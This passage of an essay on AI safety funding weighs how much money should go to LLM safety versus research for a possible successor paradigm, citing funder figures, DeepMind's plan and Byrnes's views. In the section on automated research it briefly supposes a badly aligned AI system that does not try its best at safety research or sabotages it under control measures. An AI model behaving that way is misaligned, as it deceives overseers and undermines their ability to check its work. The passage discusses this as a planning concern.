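Manifund's estimates, in millions of dollars, show a field that is growing very fast and depends heavily on one funder.

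| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Eight others | 67 | 202 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Since it provides over half of the expected total for 2026, its view of the next paradigm could matter more than everyone else's combined.

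Governments contribute too. The UK AI Security Institute has assembled £27 million for its Alignment Project, partly from companies and foundations, and has announced the first 60 grants.

None of these funders reports how much of its money depends on LLMs, so the 95% in the example is only an illustration. The nearest thing to evidence for it is a guess in *Foom & Doom 1* that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. The guess is about beliefs rather than funding, and Byrnes made it while arguing against the majority. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many of the safety researchers also expected the first human-level AI to come from the LLM paradigm, and only a handful thought it would take larger breakthroughs.

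Staff numbers are also rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. But Arb Research's third annual review of technical safety estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on just one agenda, adjusting models' behaviour by rewarding better outputs. The two estimates must define safety work differently, since together they would leave fewer than 100 people for every other technical agenda. Most of the agendas in the review concern LLMs, but Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and mostly missed work that isn't yet ready to publish.

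Some large new grants fund work that might help under any paradigm. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, an organisation that works on alignment theory and related experiments, and $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Together these grants make up only 9% of the thirteen funders' expected total for the year, and it is doubtful that all of the work would apply to every kind of AI.

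There is also a social reason to expect too little variety. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, argues that research gathers in a few clusters because safety researchers and their funders form a small, close community. Transformer is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. The model shows why this clustering could be harmful, since each funder may sensibly back the most likely paradigm and together they may leave almost nothing for the others.

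### Preparing for the paradigm we have

Google DeepMind's safety plan is the clearest case for concentrating on present methods. Shah and colleagues think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want precautions that developers could introduce at short notice, and therefore favour methods that fit today's training process. More theoretical approaches might offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. They also argue that precautions are much easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous capability will arise.

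Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep progressing under the present paradigm. If progress stalled, they say, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the danger it addresses, and the plan would "fail relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

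They don't note that the stalled case shouldn't count in favour of the LLM agenda, because money spent on LLM safety makes little difference if LLMs never become dangerous. Suppose the 70% consists of a 50% chance that LLMs become dangerous and a 20% chance that they stall with nothing to replace them. The weights are then 50 for the LLM agenda and 30 for the successor agenda, and the successor agenda's best share rises from 30% to 37.5%.

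Byrnes agrees that nobody knows which kind of AI will become dangerous. *My AGI safety research* argues that different safety researchers should therefore plan for different kinds, and that brain-like AI has far fewer resources than LLMs do. The work is hard, and Byrnes thinks both of his broad plans have severe problems. One is to give the AI particular desires directly, and the other is to base its reward function on human social instincts. Although he can learn from many existing neuroscience experiments, nobody can experiment on an AI that hasn't been invented.

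### Is it better to wait?

If the best use of money will become clearer later, funders could save some of it until then. In *Endgame safety for AGI*, Byrnes criticises a version of this idea, which is to shift resources from present research to the final stage before powerful AI, when people will know more about how it works. He accepts that some safety work can only be done then. But he thinks researchers at that stage will be worse placed than today's in other ways, and that plenty of problems are ready to work on now.

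The model can show when holding money back is better than spending it now. Suppose a funder has set aside 30% of its budget for successor research. It could spend all of this now, or spend 10 percentage points now and keep 20 in reserve. If a shift comes with enough warning, the reserve goes to successor research, and if no shift comes, it goes to LLM research. If a shift comes without warning, the reserve is wasted. The table compares keeping the reserve with spending the full 30% now, and gives the difference as an equivalent change in the total budget.

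| Value of late money | Warning certain | 50% chance of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the value of money now | +11% | −4% |
| 50% of the value of money now | −3% | −12% |

A reserve is therefore worth having only if warning is likely and money spent later is worth nearly as much as money spent now. If it is worth 80% as much, the chance of warning has to be at least about 65%.

The jump Byrnes expects would give at most two years of warning, so he wants researchers to work out alignment methods and safe testing procedures before the new paradigm attracts any attention. But in the earlier estimates, his scenario accounts for only 2 of the 30 percentage points assigned to a paradigm shift, while gradual successors account for 18 and a jump of about three years for 10. If a shift happens, the chance of useful warning is 60% if only gradual successors provide it, and 93% if the three-year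 jump does too.

Money may be worth much less if it arrives later, though. Coefficient Giving argues that resources received today are worth more than those received in two years, because organisations need time to hire, plan and expand. It also expects many new donors. If they come, their money can serve as the reserve, so present funders have less reason to save.

Money spent later can't easily buy people who already understand the problem. Coefficient Giving approved the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, and says staff time limits it more than anything else. A funder could redirect money within weeks of a breakthrough, but a researcher who had spent five years on LLMs might need a year or more to become useful on something else.

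### Will AI do the later research?

The case for waiting would be stronger if AI systems could later do most of the safety research. Shah and colleagues expect that automated researchers may make human researchers obsolete before superintelligence arrives. Aligned AI systems would then help align their successors. Shah and colleagues stress that this works only if the earlier systems are truly aligned. Control methods could stop a badly aligned system from causing severe harm, but they wouldn't make it try its best at research, and people would struggle to check new research for sabotage.

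If this works, the indirect transfer described earlier raises the model's transfer rate. Defenders of LLM research can add that it trains people and builds tools that would be useful under any paradigm.

Byrnes is happy to get help from LLMs but expects them to remain productivity tools, like programming software, rather than become independent researchers. He is more pessimistic about help from the new kind of AI itself. He thinks that by the time it was good enough to contribute to alignment research, turning it into a superintelligence would be much easier than aligning it, because alignment would need difficult new ideas and superintelligence only a little more experimentation.

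Resolution is a large bet that AI can already help with theoretical research. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that frontier systems can now make non-trivial progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check their results than researchers trying to raise scores on empirical tests. AI's recent success in mathematics makes the claim about progress believable for problems already stated precisely. It is weaker evidence about the work Byrnes describes, much of which is finding out what the problem is.

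### How funders could hedge

A share of 10% to 20% for work that doesn't depend on LLMs seems reasonable, because some LLM research may carry over to a successor, but the successor would likely also need something that LLM research can't provide. Even 10% of this year's total would be $185 million, probably more than the few researchers doing this work could spend well, so funders would have to build up to it over several years.

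The best early use of funds would be to repeat the most important LLM safety results on very different systems. The model's result depends mainly on the rate of transfer, which nobody has measured well for a change of training recipe. Researchers would learn most from testing agents trained by trial and error without human text, or the world models that start-ups are now building. If most results carried over, funders could justify spending nearly everything on LLMs, but if few did, they would have a strong reason to move money before any shift began.

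A reserve could consist mostly of conditional promises rather than cash. Resolution's grant is a useful precedent, since $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. A funder could make similar agreements that release money when there are signs of a new paradigm, such as a rival method that improves faster with compute than LLMs do at several model sizes. It should write down the conditions in advance, because people who have built careers on LLMs may be slow to accept that the evidence has changed. It could also pay some LLM researchers to spend a day a week on rival methods, so that some people would be ready to use the money once it was released.

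Theory needs steady support because it depends on long periods of thought that a sudden increase in funding can't replace. In the model's 70/30 split, a dollar of general theory, which applies under both paradigms, is worth more than a dollar of specialised research if it is at least half as useful in each case. At 95/5, it beats LLM research if it is at least 11% as useful. There also seem to be people to fund. Manifund reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that accepts correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, though many of the rest may not have been good enough.

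Successor research carries a risk of its own, because working out how a future AI would learn might help somebody build it sooner. Byrnes refuses to discuss some of his ideas for this reason, according to the same essay on endgame safety. The model omits this risk. Funders could reduce it by favouring work on what goals to give such an AI, which seems safer to publish than work on how it would learn.
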